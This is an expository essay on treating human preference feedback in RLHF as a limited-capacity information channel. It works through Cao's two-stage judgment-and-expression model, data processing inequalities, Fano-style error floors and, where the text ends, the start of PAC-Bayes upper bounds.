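# Human feedback as a finite-capacity channel: what limits how much of a person's intent can reach a learner

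## Preference training and the measurement of information

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Usually, a person called the rater picks the better of two answers, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind of answers raters pick. The rater's intent, U, is what they want from the system. The learner never observes U, but receives the feedback, Y, and the context, S, which both the rater and the learner can see, such as the question and the two candidate answers. Information theory can make precise how much of U can reach the learner through Y, if the rater is treated as a communication channel with limited capacity.

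*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human judgment as resource-limited and feedback as a constrained channel, combining earlier ideas from information theory, economics and machine learning. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out how much information any noisy channel can carry. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described people as deciding with limited resources and often settling for an option that is good enough, an idea economists call bounded rationality. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern form of the training method to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of agents playing Atari games. Cao's paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and contains mathematics but no experiments.

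### From comparisons to a trained model

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the learner does. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that for many real problems, writing such a rule is as hard as solving the problem, and that for matters of taste, a true rule may not exist. People can still compare answers, and Lambert regards this as one of the main reasons preference training works, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

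The standard recipe for preference training dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI published in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text and teach it to respond to requests by training it on roughly ten thousand example questions and answers. They then collect labels by showing a rater a prompt x and two answers. The rater chooses one answer, and the label records the choice. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning models of an environment from preferences, adds a third label value for ties, but most language-model work forces a choice or discards the strength of the preference.

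From these labels the developers fit a reward model. Usually this is the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, a), for answer a to prompt x. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

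The log-odds of preferring a to b equal the gap between their scores. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 0.85 gives about 70%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Choices are therefore random by assumption, and most random when the two answers have similar scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable, by lowering the average of the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, so the second kind of pair has a much larger effect on the scores.

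The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Comparisons therefore can't determine the scores' absolute level. Lambert considers the model an approximation that often works well, but raters do depart from it, and some of those departures remain no matter how many labels are collected.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy and written π, generates answers to further prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (InstructGPT used one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

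E[r(x, a)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref).

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of its starting model, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what raters want. Most of the computing effort goes into this step. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives 60 petaflop/s-days for it in the largest InstructGPT model, compared with 4.9 for the training on worked examples.

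No person looks at the answers during that final optimization. The model learns about the rater's intent only from the labels, the worked examples, and what its earlier training text taught it about people.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same labels and Bradley–Terry assumption but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It trains the policy directly to favor chosen answers over rejected ones more than the starting model does.

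*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model saw in training, reports that modern recipes typically combine worked examples, DPO and reinforcement learning. A growing share of the reinforcement learning uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of raters. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes preference training as the component that handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to check. He also reports that AI models now supply many of the preference labels in openly published datasets. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and they have not disclosed the proportion of human to machine labels in their latest models.

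### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

h(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. (Most textbooks write a capital H, a letter that here stands for the rater's judgment.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since an observer can mostly guess the result in advance.

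Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = h(X) − h(X | Y), where h(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, the suit of a card drawn at random from a full deck has 2 bits of entropy. Learning the card's colour leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit of entropy, so the colour carries 1 bit about the suit. Independent variables have zero mutual information. If both parties already know some context S, the relevant quantity is I(X;Y | S), which measures only what Y adds about X beyond S.

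A noisy channel is a rule that assigns to each input x the probabilities p(y | x) of the possible outputs. The simplest one takes a 0 or a 1 and flips it with some fixed probability f. How much information gets across depends on the noise and also on how often the sender uses each input, and Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the most it can carry per use when the sender picks the best mix:

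C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

For the flipping channel the best mix is half zeros and half ones, and C = 1 − h(f), where h(f) is the entropy of a coin with probability f of heads. With 10% flips the capacity is 0.53 bits. With 50% flips it is zero, because the output has nothing to do with the input. (At 100% flips it is a full bit again: the receiver only has to reverse every symbol.)

Shannon showed that a sender with long enough codes can make the probability of error as small as they like at any rate below C, but that no code can do so above C. Cao defines capacity a little differently. He holds the distribution of intents fixed instead of maximizing over it, so the figure depends on what the people in question want.

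A label on a pair of answers is a channel of the flipping kind. Say that one of two answers is the one the rater really wants, that the learner has no idea which, and that the label picks it out 70% of the time, whichever it is. Before the label arrives, the learner's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds stand at 70 to 30, and the remaining uncertainty is

h(0.3) = −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.881 bits.

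A preference label that is right 70% of the time takes up one bit in the dataset but carries only 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits about the right answer, where 0.881 bits is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. Even with ideal coding, which raters do not attempt, conveying one bit reliably would take between eight and nine such labels. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.531 bits, more than four times as much.

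A label that is right 70% of the time adds at most 0.119 bits. If the learner was already 90% sure which answer the rater wanted, the label adds only 0.044 bits.

### What later processing can and cannot do

Everything downstream of the rater, from cleaning the labels to optimizing the policy, works on the feedback and not on the intent behind it. The data processing inequality limits what such work can achieve. If X influences Z, and Z influences Y, and Y depends on X only by way of Z (in symbols, X → Z → Y), then

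I(X;Y) ≤ min{ I(X;Z), I(Z;Y) }.

The inequality means that no later step in a chain can restore information that an earlier step lost. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the picture crisper, but it adds no evidence about the number. Cao applies the inequality to the chain U → H → Y, where U is the person's intent, H is their unspoken judgment and Y is their feedback. Within each context, the feedback can therefore carry no more information about the intent than the judgment did.

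Under the inequality, a learner cannot extract from the labels information they never contained, but it can know things from other sources. A reader can often restore a garbled sentence because they know the language, and a model that has read a great deal of human writing can likewise make good guesses about what a rater wants. Such a model starts with a lower h(U | S).

### Random error and merged cases

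Loss in a channel comes in two forms that call for different remedies. One is random error, where the rater sometimes picks the wrong answer, through inattention or because the choice is close, but picks the right one more than half the time. Collecting several labels and taking the majority reduces this error. If independent labels are each right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time, the majority of nine 90%, and the majority of twenty-one 97%. Each added label helps less because it partly duplicates the others. Two labels on the same pair together carry 0.219 bits, less than the 0.237 they would carry if they didn't overlap.

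The other form of loss occurs when two different intents produce the same feedback. For example, if one answer in a pair is both shorter and the only correct one, a rater who wants short answers and a rater who wants correct answers will both choose it. Even a million labels on that pair would give the learner no information about which kind of rater produced them.

Two intents, u₁ and u₂, merge exactly when p(y | u₁, s) = p(y | u₂, s) for every possible response y and every context s that the raters see. Each label then multiplies the learner's odds between the two intents by 1, leaving them unchanged. Under random error, the two probabilities differ, so each label shifts the odds. If labels are right 70% of the time, for example, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

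The independence of raters' errors matters here too. If raters who cannot check the facts all pick the longer answer, their labels will agree closely whichever answer is correct, and this agreement would look like low noise.

Raters with different preferences can give the same labels, and sometimes a better question will distinguish them. For example, a pair in which the short answer is wrong and the long one is right would separate a rater who favors brevity from one who favors correctness. Other differences can't be recovered from comparisons, because comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of a rater's scores. A rater who finds both answers excellent and one who finds both dreadful may give identical labels on every pair, and only another kind of response, such as a rating, could tell them apart.

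Lambert describes early projects that had raters mark strength of preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a binary label before training the reward model, so that "slightly better" and "far better" became the same record. Repeated labels can recover part of this difference if raters err in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. For example, a small gap in value might produce a 70% majority and a larger gap an 88% majority. This depends on raters being inconsistent, because a perfectly consistent rater would pick the better answer every time in both cases, and repeating the comparison would not show how much better it was.

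## The two-stage model: judgment, then expression

Cao divides the path from a person's intent to their feedback into two stages. In the cognitive stage, the rater reads the prompt and the answers and forms a judgment, H. In the articulation stage, the rater turns that judgment into feedback, Y, by pressing a button, giving a rating or writing a comment. Suppose a rater wants to pick the medically correct answer from two. They may overlook a wrong dosage and prefer the dangerous answer, which is an error of judgment. Or they may notice the dosage but press the wrong button, which is an error of expression that gives the learner the same label.

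The model is the chain U → H → Y within each context S. Given the judgment H and the context S, the intent U has no further effect on the feedback Y: p(Y | U, H, S) = p(Y | H, S). A rater who votes against their own opinion to push the system in some direction would break this condition, unless H includes the rater's plan as well as their opinion.

### Capacity at each stage

A person can judge a pair of answers in many ways, from skimming both to checking every claim. Cao collects the ways open to them in a set of admissible judgment processes, F_cog. Each process is a rule p(H | U, S) that assigns probabilities to the possible judgments. Another set, F_art, holds the admissible ways of expressing a judgment, p(Y | H, S). For a particular context s, Cao defines

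C_cog(s) = sup over F_cog of I(U;H | S = s), the cognitive capacity,

C_art(s) = sup over F_art of I(H;Y | S = s), the articulation capacity,

C_tot(s) = min{ C_cog(s), C_art(s) }, the total capacity.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no admissible process exceeds, so each capacity describes the person at their best. Averaging over the contexts that actually come up gives C̄_tot = Σ p(s) C_tot(s). The central inequality of the model is

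I(U;Y | S) ≤ C̄_tot.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a context s and ask how much H and Y together reveal about U. The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of counting it:

I(U; H,Y | s) = I(U;H | s) + I(U;Y | H,s) = I(U;Y | s) + I(U;H | Y,s).

The term I(U;Y | H,s) is zero, because feedback adds no information about the intent once the judgment is known. The term I(U;H | Y,s) cannot be negative. Hence I(U;Y | s) ≤ I(U;H | s), which is at most C_cog(s). The same argument applied to what U and H together reveal about Y gives I(U;Y | s) ≤ I(H;Y | s), which is at most C_art(s). So I(U;Y | s) is at most the smaller of the two capacities, and averaging both sides over contexts completes the proof.

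It matters that the smaller capacity is taken for each prompt before averaging. Suppose half the prompts ask for a proof, where the rater can barely judge the answers (0.1 bits) but could easily report a verdict (0.9 bits). The other half ask for a letter of condolence, where the rater can easily judge the answers (0.9 bits) but the form has no good way to record the judgment (0.1 bits). Each stage has an average capacity of 0.5 bits, yet C̄_tot is only 0.1 bits. A laboratory that used the smaller of the two averages would overestimate the limit by a factor of five.

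The inequality also leaves out what the context alone reveals. A prompt that ends "in one sentence, please" gives the learner evidence about the person's wishes before anyone labels anything. Cao counts this separately as I(U;S), so the context and the label together carry I(U;S) + I(U;Y | S).

### How this differs from Shannon's capacity

Shannon varies the input to a fixed channel, whereas Cao fixes the distribution of intents and varies the person's way of judging within F_cog.

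The mix of intents can change Cao's number considerably. Suppose a rater misjudges which of two answers they want 10% of the time, and this is the only admissible way of judging. If the two intents are equally common, the judgment carries 0.531 bits. If nine people in ten want the first answer, it carries 0.211 bits, because the intent was easier to predict. Shannon's capacity is 0.531 bits in both cases.

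Articulation capacity also depends on the judgment stage, because calculating I(H;Y | S = s) requires a distribution for H. A button press that goes wrong 20% of the time carries 0.278 bits if the rater's judgments split evenly between the two answers, and 0.105 bits if 90% of them favor the same one. A figure measured in one setting can therefore fail as a bound in another, as when ordinary raters on evenly split pairs exceed the 0.105 bits measured on lopsided ones. A bound that holds for every judgment stage requires taking the supremum over both sets at once.

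A person's capacity may also depend on the questions they are asked. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) models a person and a machine who look for a target by answering questions about where it lies. The model assumes that the machine's error rate stays constant, while the person's rises as the search closes in and the questions become finer. If a person's error rate rose from 10% on coarse questions to 40% on fine ones, their capacity would fall from 0.531 bits per answer to 0.029.

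A sender with good codes can also reach Shannon's capacity, but nothing ensures that a rater reaches Cao's. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) state in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* that a sender with θ bits to pass on per use of the flipping channel can get min(θ, C) of them through. The codes add redundancy, so later symbols help correct earlier ones. A person comparing two summaries doesn't choose between them in a way that corrects a mistake they made on the previous pair.

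### When both stages err

Without such codes, the smaller capacity is only an upper bound, and the true figure can fall well below it. Take evenly split intents again, with errors in 10% of judgments and 20% of expressions, each independent of the other. The judgment stage carries 0.531 bits and the articulation stage 0.278, so the bound is 0.278. The label is wrong if exactly one of the stages errs, because two errors cancel. This happens with probability

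0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26,

and a label that is wrong 26% of the time carries 1 − h(0.26) = 0.173 bits. The bound is 60% too high.

Better coding at the articulation stage alone would not close this gap. If a rater saved up thousands of judgments and sent them in an ideal code, still with one button press per judgment, each label would carry at most 0.173 bits about the intents, because the code would protect mistaken judgments as carefully as correct ones. Approaching 0.278 bits per label would require encoding the intents themselves before they reach the judgment stage.

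The bound can also mislead anyone deciding what to improve. If expression is the tighter stage, the smaller capacity stays the same however much judgment improves, which suggests that better judgment would be wasted effort. Working through some other error rates gives a different answer:

| Judgment errors | Expression errors | Smaller capacity (bits) | Information in the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
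| 10% | 20% | 0.278 | 0.173 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.278 | 0.222 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 |

Halving the judgment errors raises the information in each label by more than a quarter but does not change the bound. Halving the expression errors helps more, and here the bound correctly indicates which improvement is more valuable. The bound equals the actual information per label only when one stage keeps everything that matters about the intent, as in the row without judgment errors.

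### Strong data processing inequalities

Information theorists have a sharper tool for chains of this kind. The ordinary data processing inequality only rules out a gain, and would be satisfied by a second stage that lost nothing. A strong data processing inequality also states how much a noisy stage must lose:

I(U;Y) ≤ η · I(U;H).

The contraction coefficient, η, is the largest share of H's information about anything that can survive into Y. Polyanskiy and Wu give it for the flipping channel as η = (1 − 2f)², where f is the probability of a flip. If 20% of judgments are expressed wrongly, η is 0.36, so at most 0.36 × 0.531 = 0.191 bits reach the label. When intents are evenly split, we can also read the chain backwards and use the judgment stage's coefficient, 0.64. This gives a bound of 0.64 × 0.278 = 0.178 bits, close to the true value of 0.173.

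The remaining gap comes from using a single factor for every amount of information. Polyanskiy and Wu also describe a curve giving the most that can survive for each amount t that enters. For the flipping channel with t between 0 and 1 it is

1 − h(f(1 − g) + g(1 − f)), where g is the error rate, at most one half, for which h(g) = 1 − t.

Setting t to 0.531 makes g equal to 0.1, and with f at 0.2 the curve gives exactly 0.173 bits.

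These tools require more knowledge of the stages than the smaller capacity does. The coefficient above covers every possible distribution of judgments. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) also discusses a coefficient for one source and one channel together, which fits Cao's model better because the intents there have a fixed distribution. This coefficient is never larger than the general one and may be smaller, but it is usually harder to calculate. A much simpler coefficient, introduced by Roland Dobrushin in 1956, depends only on the two judgments whose label probabilities differ most. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) notes that it is an upper bound on all the others, so the limit it gives is valid but can be loose. In the running example it is 0.6, which gives a limit of 0.319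 bits, looser than the 0.278 bits from the smaller capacity.

Contraction also limits what a rater can gain by expressing one judgment several times. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that n uses of a channel can pass on at most a share 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ of the information, even if the sender sees each output before choosing the next input. With 20% errors of expression, the limit is 36% for one press of the button, 59% for two and 89% for five. With more presses, it approaches 100% of the 0.531 bits the judgment contained. Repetition can correct errors of expression but not an error in the judgment itself.

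This method misses some losses. Suppose a person wants the correct answer and accurately judges which answer is correct and which has the warmer tone, where correctness and tone are independent. The label follows the tone. The judgment then carries one bit about the intent and the label carries one bit about the judgment, so the smaller capacity is one bit, yet the label carries no information about the intent. A contraction coefficient doesn't help, because information about tone passes through intact and η is therefore 1. According to Polyanskiy and Wu, with a fixed distribution over finitely many judgments, the coefficient is below 1 exactly when any two judgments are linked by a chain in which each judgment can produce the same label as the next. Here no chain links the judgments that favor one answer's tone to those that favor the other's, because the two groups never produce the same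 label.

### The sets of admissible processes

The inequality holds whatever F_cog and F_art contain, but its usefulness depends on what they contain. If F_cog included every conceivable process, it would include one in which H copies U. Cognitive capacity would then equal h(U | S = s), all of the learner's uncertainty about the intent, and the model would place no limit on cognition. Cao does not specify either set for any real rater or task. He asks people who apply the model to report how they specify the sets for each context, and leaves measuring capacity to future work.

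One could specify F_cog by counting the distinctions a person can make. If a rater can hold only eight grades of quality in mind, H takes at most eight values and carries at most 3 bits. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) derives such counts from an agent's memory. In one example, an agent with 16 memory states can distinguish 781 classes of past observations, while an agent with one state can distinguish only 289. Below a certain communication rate, the agent with less memory cannot recover distinctions that the other agent's intended actions depend on.

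Capacity here means the size of an agent's vocabulary of distinctions, and Nixon assumes a noiseless channel between sender and receiver. When he applies the theory to people and AI systems, the AI is the sender and the person the receiver, so the threshold does not directly limit what a rater can convey to a learner. He also calls his applications to alignment qualitative unless they follow directly from a theorem. Even so, his counts show what the admissible set, which Cao leaves unspecified, might look like.

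*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) avoids the problem by dropping the sets. Its model has a single stage from the hidden target to the human signal. The paper calls the mutual information between them, I(U;Y) in the notation used here, the "effective capacity", and takes no supremum over ways of judging. The quantity therefore describes the feedback people actually give instead of the best they could give, and a researcher could estimate it on tasks where the right answer is known. It leaves out the context, although the learner in the paper's set-up sees the inputs as well as the feedback. Cao handles this more carefully by conditioning on S.

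Rodriguez Dominguez divides the loss into three kinds: random noise, systematic distortion by the rater's preferences, and semantic compression, in which different targets receive the same description. He offers a formula that adds the three but calls it heuristic. These kinds don't correspond to Cao's stages. Noise can enter while a person forms a judgment or while they express it, and different intents can become indistinguishable at either stage.

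Locating the loss in one of Cao's stages is harder, because the learner never observes H. A label that is wrong 26% of the time could come from 10% errors of judgment and 20% errors of expression, from the reverse, or from perfect judgment and a form that causes all the errors. Even a researcher who knows the intent cannot distinguish these cases from intents and labels alone. Separating them requires another measurement of the judgment, such as asking for the same opinion in two formats, and an assumption about how the two responses relate.

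### Adding up over many labels

To extend the single-label limit to a dataset, Cao assumes that each label has its own intent and context, drawn independently from the same distribution, and that each label depends only on that intent and context, which makes the channel memoryless. The total information is then exactly the sum of the information in each label, so m labels carry at most m · C̄_tot bits about the m intents beyond what their contexts reveal. Cao's error bounds use both the single-label limit and this sum.

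Real labels come in batches, and each person's wishes persist from one label to the next. *Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020) also assumes that annotations are independent, but acknowledges that they can be correlated when one user reviews a series of items in a session. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains how demanding strict independence is. Coders must make their mistakes independently of one another, and a text may influence the coding only through its true label, so a text that confuses everyone would violate the assumption.

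Cao's assumption is weaker in one respect, because S includes the prompt and the answers, so the error rate may vary from item to item. But S does not cover everything else that labels share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the effects of the item, the annotator and the context of annotation on labelling outcomes, and uses a dataset on annotation errors to show that this framework can isolate structured sources of error. Cao's S covers the item, but it can include the annotator's habits only if the learner knows who gave which label, and the learner usually can't observe context such as a rater's fatigue on a particular afternoon.

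Cao remarks that if intents are related across labels, or if the channel has memory, the exact sum becomes an upper bound. This is correct for the information in the feedback when intents are related, because the labels overlap and together carry no more than the sum of their separate contributions. It is wrong for a channel with memory. Suppose half of all raters have the two buttons swapped for a whole session, nobody knows which raters they are, and raters make no other errors. A single label carries no information, because it is as likely to be reversed as not, so the sum over any number of labels is zero. But two labels from the same session reveal whether the rater wanted the answer in the same position both times, because a swap reverses both labels. If the intents are independent and evenly split, the two labels together carry one bit.

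The cascade inequality still holds if we treat the whole session as a single use of a larger channel, with all the intents as input and all the labels as output. But we can't find the session's total information by measuring one label and multiplying by m. In practice, shared errors can make labels redundant when raters repeat one another's mistakes. They can also make labels more informative together than separately when a learner can detect the common error and undo it.

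### Which stage is tighter

Cao suggests that judgment usually limits the channel more than expression does, citing research in economics and cognitive science that treats attention and mental effort as scarce. This research is a reason to expect a limit on judgment, but it doesn't establish that the limit is lower than the one on expression for a given task.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, however rich the judgment behind it. Judgment is therefore the bottleneck in a pairwise comparison only if it carries less than one bit about the person's intent, and this threshold is lower still if expression is noisy. That is plausible for a rater who can hardly follow the two long proofs being compared, but much less so for a reader who can list five distinct faults in an essay and has only one button to press. Letting that reader write a paragraph instead greatly raises the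 limit on expression without changing their judgment of the essay, so the design of the feedback form alone can change which stage is the bottleneck.

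## What limited capacity proves about error

How often a learner gets a person's intent wrong depends on the number of possible intents as well as on C, the maximum number of bits that feedback can carry about intent. One bit can settle a choice between two intents, but not among a thousand. Cao proves a lower bound on the learner's error that depends on both quantities, and an upper bound that also depends on C. The lower bound is correct, but it applies to a learner that receives one piece of feedback about each new intent, and most preference training doesn't work that way. The upper bound is much weaker, and in the simplest case it never guarantees better performance than tossing a coin.

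Cao posted the preprint in September 2025. It appears to have no peer-reviewed version or published reply, so readers have to judge the argument by its proofs and assumptions.

### From information to a minimum error

The proof of the lower bound starts with a list of M intents that the learner has to tell apart, u₁ to u_M, and one suitable action for each, a₁ to a_M. An action is whatever the learner does, such as giving a particular answer. The loss ℓ(u, a), a number between 0 and 1, measures how bad action a is for someone who wants u, and the average loss is called the risk. Each action on the list has to suit its own intent and fail all the others:

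ℓ(u_i, a_i) ≤ ε, and ℓ(u_j, a_i) ≥ ε + Δ for every j ≠ i.

The number Δ is the separation between intents. Suppose a person has ten yes-or-no requirements for an answer, such as short or long, formal or casual, with or without sources, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1024 possible intents. If an answer that misses any requirement is worthless, the loss is 0 when all ten are met and 1 otherwise (the "0–1 loss"), so ε = 0 and Δ = 1.

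The learner may also take an action that isn't on the list, so Cao adds a second condition to ensure that no action serves two intents well. Each possible action must be assignable to one intent on the list so that its loss is at least ε + Δ for all the others.

This condition excludes good compromises. Suppose a bland answer has a loss of only 0.3 whatever the person wants. A learner that always gives it has a risk of 0.3 without any feedback, so no valid lower bound can exceed 0.3, and the condition limits ε + Δ to at most that value. Compromises also matter for numerical targets. If the person may want an answer of 100, 200 or 300 words, a 150-word answer is only 50 words from two of those targets. Cao therefore uses half the distance between neighbouring targets to set the separation for squared error, which makes it a quarter of what the full distance would give.

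Now suppose the person's intent is equally likely to be any of the M on the list, whatever the context. Call its index J. The learner sees the feedback and the context and acts, and Ĵ is the index assigned to that action. Whenever Ĵ differs from J, the loss is at least ε + Δ, so

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) · P(Ĵ ≠ J).

This reduces the problem to guessing an index, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well anyone can guess. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking how much uncertainty about J is left for someone who knows the guess. They first need to find out whether the guess is right, which takes at most one bit. Only if it is wrong do they need to find out which of the other M − 1 indices is correct, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. With P_e for the probability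 of a wrong guess, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at most

h(P_e) + P_e · log₂(M − 1) ≤ 1 + P_e · log₂ M.

The uncertainty was log₂ M bits at the start. By the data processing inequality, the guess can't remove more of it than the feedback does, which is at most C bits. So log₂ M − C is at most 1 + P_e · log₂ M, and rearranging gives P_e ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. Together with the first step, this yields Cao's lower bound:

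risk ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. (Cao uses natural logarithms, so the 1 appears in his paper as log 2.) For the ten requirements, with 0–1 loss and feedback that carries one bit, the error floor is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

The same formula gives the capacity that a target risk r requires:

C ≥ (1 − r/(ε + Δ)) · log₂ M − 1.

Achieving a risk of 0.1 with 1024 intents requires at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits of feedback about each intent. With twenty requirements instead of ten, it takes at least 17 bits. The necessary capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of intents, and Cao infers that systems meant to serve many different values need proportionally better feedback.

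The lower bound on risk is an average over a set of equally likely intents, chosen because they are hard to tell apart. It implies that every learner has at least this much risk on some intent in the set, but not that real users often have such intents. A learner that can already guess much of what people want faces an easier task than this one.

### How tight the floor is

The derivation rounds h(P_e) up to 1 and M − 1 up to M. Without this rounding, Fano's inequality gives an error floor of 0.836 instead of 0.8 for the ten requirements. A channel that carries one bit can reach this floor exactly if it outputs the correct intent 16.4% of the time and otherwise outputs a wrong one at random.

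A yes-or-no label that never errs also carries one bit, but it leaves the learner with a much higher risk. The learner can respond in only two ways, one for each value of the label, and each response suits at most one intent. The learner is therefore right for at most two of the 1024 intents, which means a risk of at least 0.998. So the floor is valid for pairwise comparisons but very loose, and two channels with the same capacity can lead to quite different errors.

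The formula also gives no useful lower bound on error when there are only two possible intents, because log₂ 2 is 1 and the right-hand side can't be positive. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the version without rounding here. For a label that is right 70% of the time, that version gives a lower bound of 0.30, which is exactly the error of a learner that follows the label.

Rankings show a bigger problem. Suppose the learner has to rank ten items by a person's preference, and the loss is the share of the 45 pairs that it puts in the wrong order. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, but two of them may differ on a single pair, so Cao sets Δ to 1/45. With one bit of feedback the floor is 0.020, which is less than one wrong pair, while a random order gets half the pairs wrong on average. Even with useless feedback, the floor can't exceed 1/45, because the proof counts every wrong order as having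 only one wrong pair, even if it has thirty.

A variant of Fano's inequality that allows near misses gives a better bound on average error. Scarlett and Cevher's form divides the number of intents M by the number within a chosen distance of the learner's estimate. For ten items, 84,592 orders differ from any given order on at most 11 of the 45 pairs, so this ratio is about 43. A learner with one bit of feedback then gets at least 12 pairs wrong with probability at least 0.63. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) uses Markov's inequality to turn such a probability into a bound on the average error. Here, the average fraction of pairs wrong is at least 12/45 × 0.63, or about 0.17.

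That is eight times Cao's figure, but it is probably still well below the lowest error any learner could achieve with a single label. For example, a label might show which of two opposite orders is closer to the person's own. A learner that adopts the closer order still gets 40% of pairs wrong on average.

### Fresh intents and persistent intents

The lower bound doesn't contain m, the number of labels in the dataset. Cao concludes that more labels alone can't lower the risk below this bound if the complexity of the intents and the capacity of the channel are fixed. This follows from how he sets up the problem. The learner's action depends on the context and on one feedback signal Y about the intent it is trying to serve. The other labels concern other intents, drawn independently. The learner can use them to learn how to interpret a label, for example that raters are right 70% of the time,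 but the bound holds even for a learner that already knows this.

The result changes if one intent persists over many labels. Suppose a hospital has chosen one of the 1024 combinations of requirements as its house style, and all its raters judge answers by that style. Every label is then evidence about the same U. Scarlett and Cevher show that if the labels are independent of one another once the intent and the questions are known, the information they carry together is at most the sum of what each carries:

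I(U; Y₁, …, Y_m | S₁, …, S_m) ≤ mC.

With m labels that each carry C bits, the floor becomes (ε + Δ) · (1 − (mC + 1)/log₂ M), which falls as m grows. A label that is right 70% of the time carries 0.119 bits, so for M = 1024 intents the floor reaches zero at about 76 labels.

The floor on error falls to zero only with at least 76 labels, and even that many don't ensure low error. For instance, the hospital could ask about each of the ten requirements separately, using pairs of answers that differ only in that requirement, and take the majority label for each. The learner would then get the whole style right only 26% of the time with seven labels per requirement (70 in all), and 91% of the time with 31 (310 in all). The Fano bound shows only that an error of 10% takes at least 68 labels. Better codes could narrow this gap. Scarlett and Cevher show that the limit on total information also holds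 when the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers.

Real preference training is closer to the hospital example. The learner in Cao's model has Y when it acts, but a deployed model answers each prompt without labels on candidate answers to that prompt. It has only the prompt and the weights that earlier labels helped to shape. Those labels are useful to the extent that the wishes behind them persist, such as a general preference for accurate answers or a polite tone. Evidence about such wishes accumulates, so more labels can reduce the error until another limit applies.

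Other wishes belong to one person on one occasion. If a user wants a particular combination of the ten requirements today and the prompt doesn't reveal which, the model has no feedback about it. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 1024, and a million labels about other people's wishes won't improve it. Cao's claim holds here, but we hardly need a theory of limited capacity to show it, because the channel carries no information about this intent.

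His set-up does fit a system that shows the user two drafts, lets them pick one and then writes a final answer. The choice is a new signal about a new intent, and a single choice can't convey ten requirements. But Cao also suggests that the floor could help explain the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that sometimes follows preference training. The theorem doesn't support this, because it covers only how well a learner can identify an intent, not how training affects unrelated skills.

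In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi proves a different kind of limit, a minimum on how much people and AI systems must communicate before they approximately agree on a set of objectives. That setting is closer to the case of an intent that persists, because more communication can bring agreement.

### An upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory

A learner's error can't go below the error floor. Cao also sets a ceiling, a level the error is guaranteed to stay below. He takes this guarantee from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how much worse a trained system can do on new cases than on its training data.

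Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Let its average loss on m independent examples be r̂ and its true risk be R. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ r̂ + √(log(1/δ) / (2m)),

where log is the natural logarithm from here on. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039.

A learner that tries many rules and keeps the one with the lowest training loss may have picked one that did well by luck. The guarantee must therefore hold for all N rules at once, which changes log(1/δ) to log(N/δ). With a million rules, the margin rises to 0.092. Alquier attributes the added log N to having to learn which rule is best.

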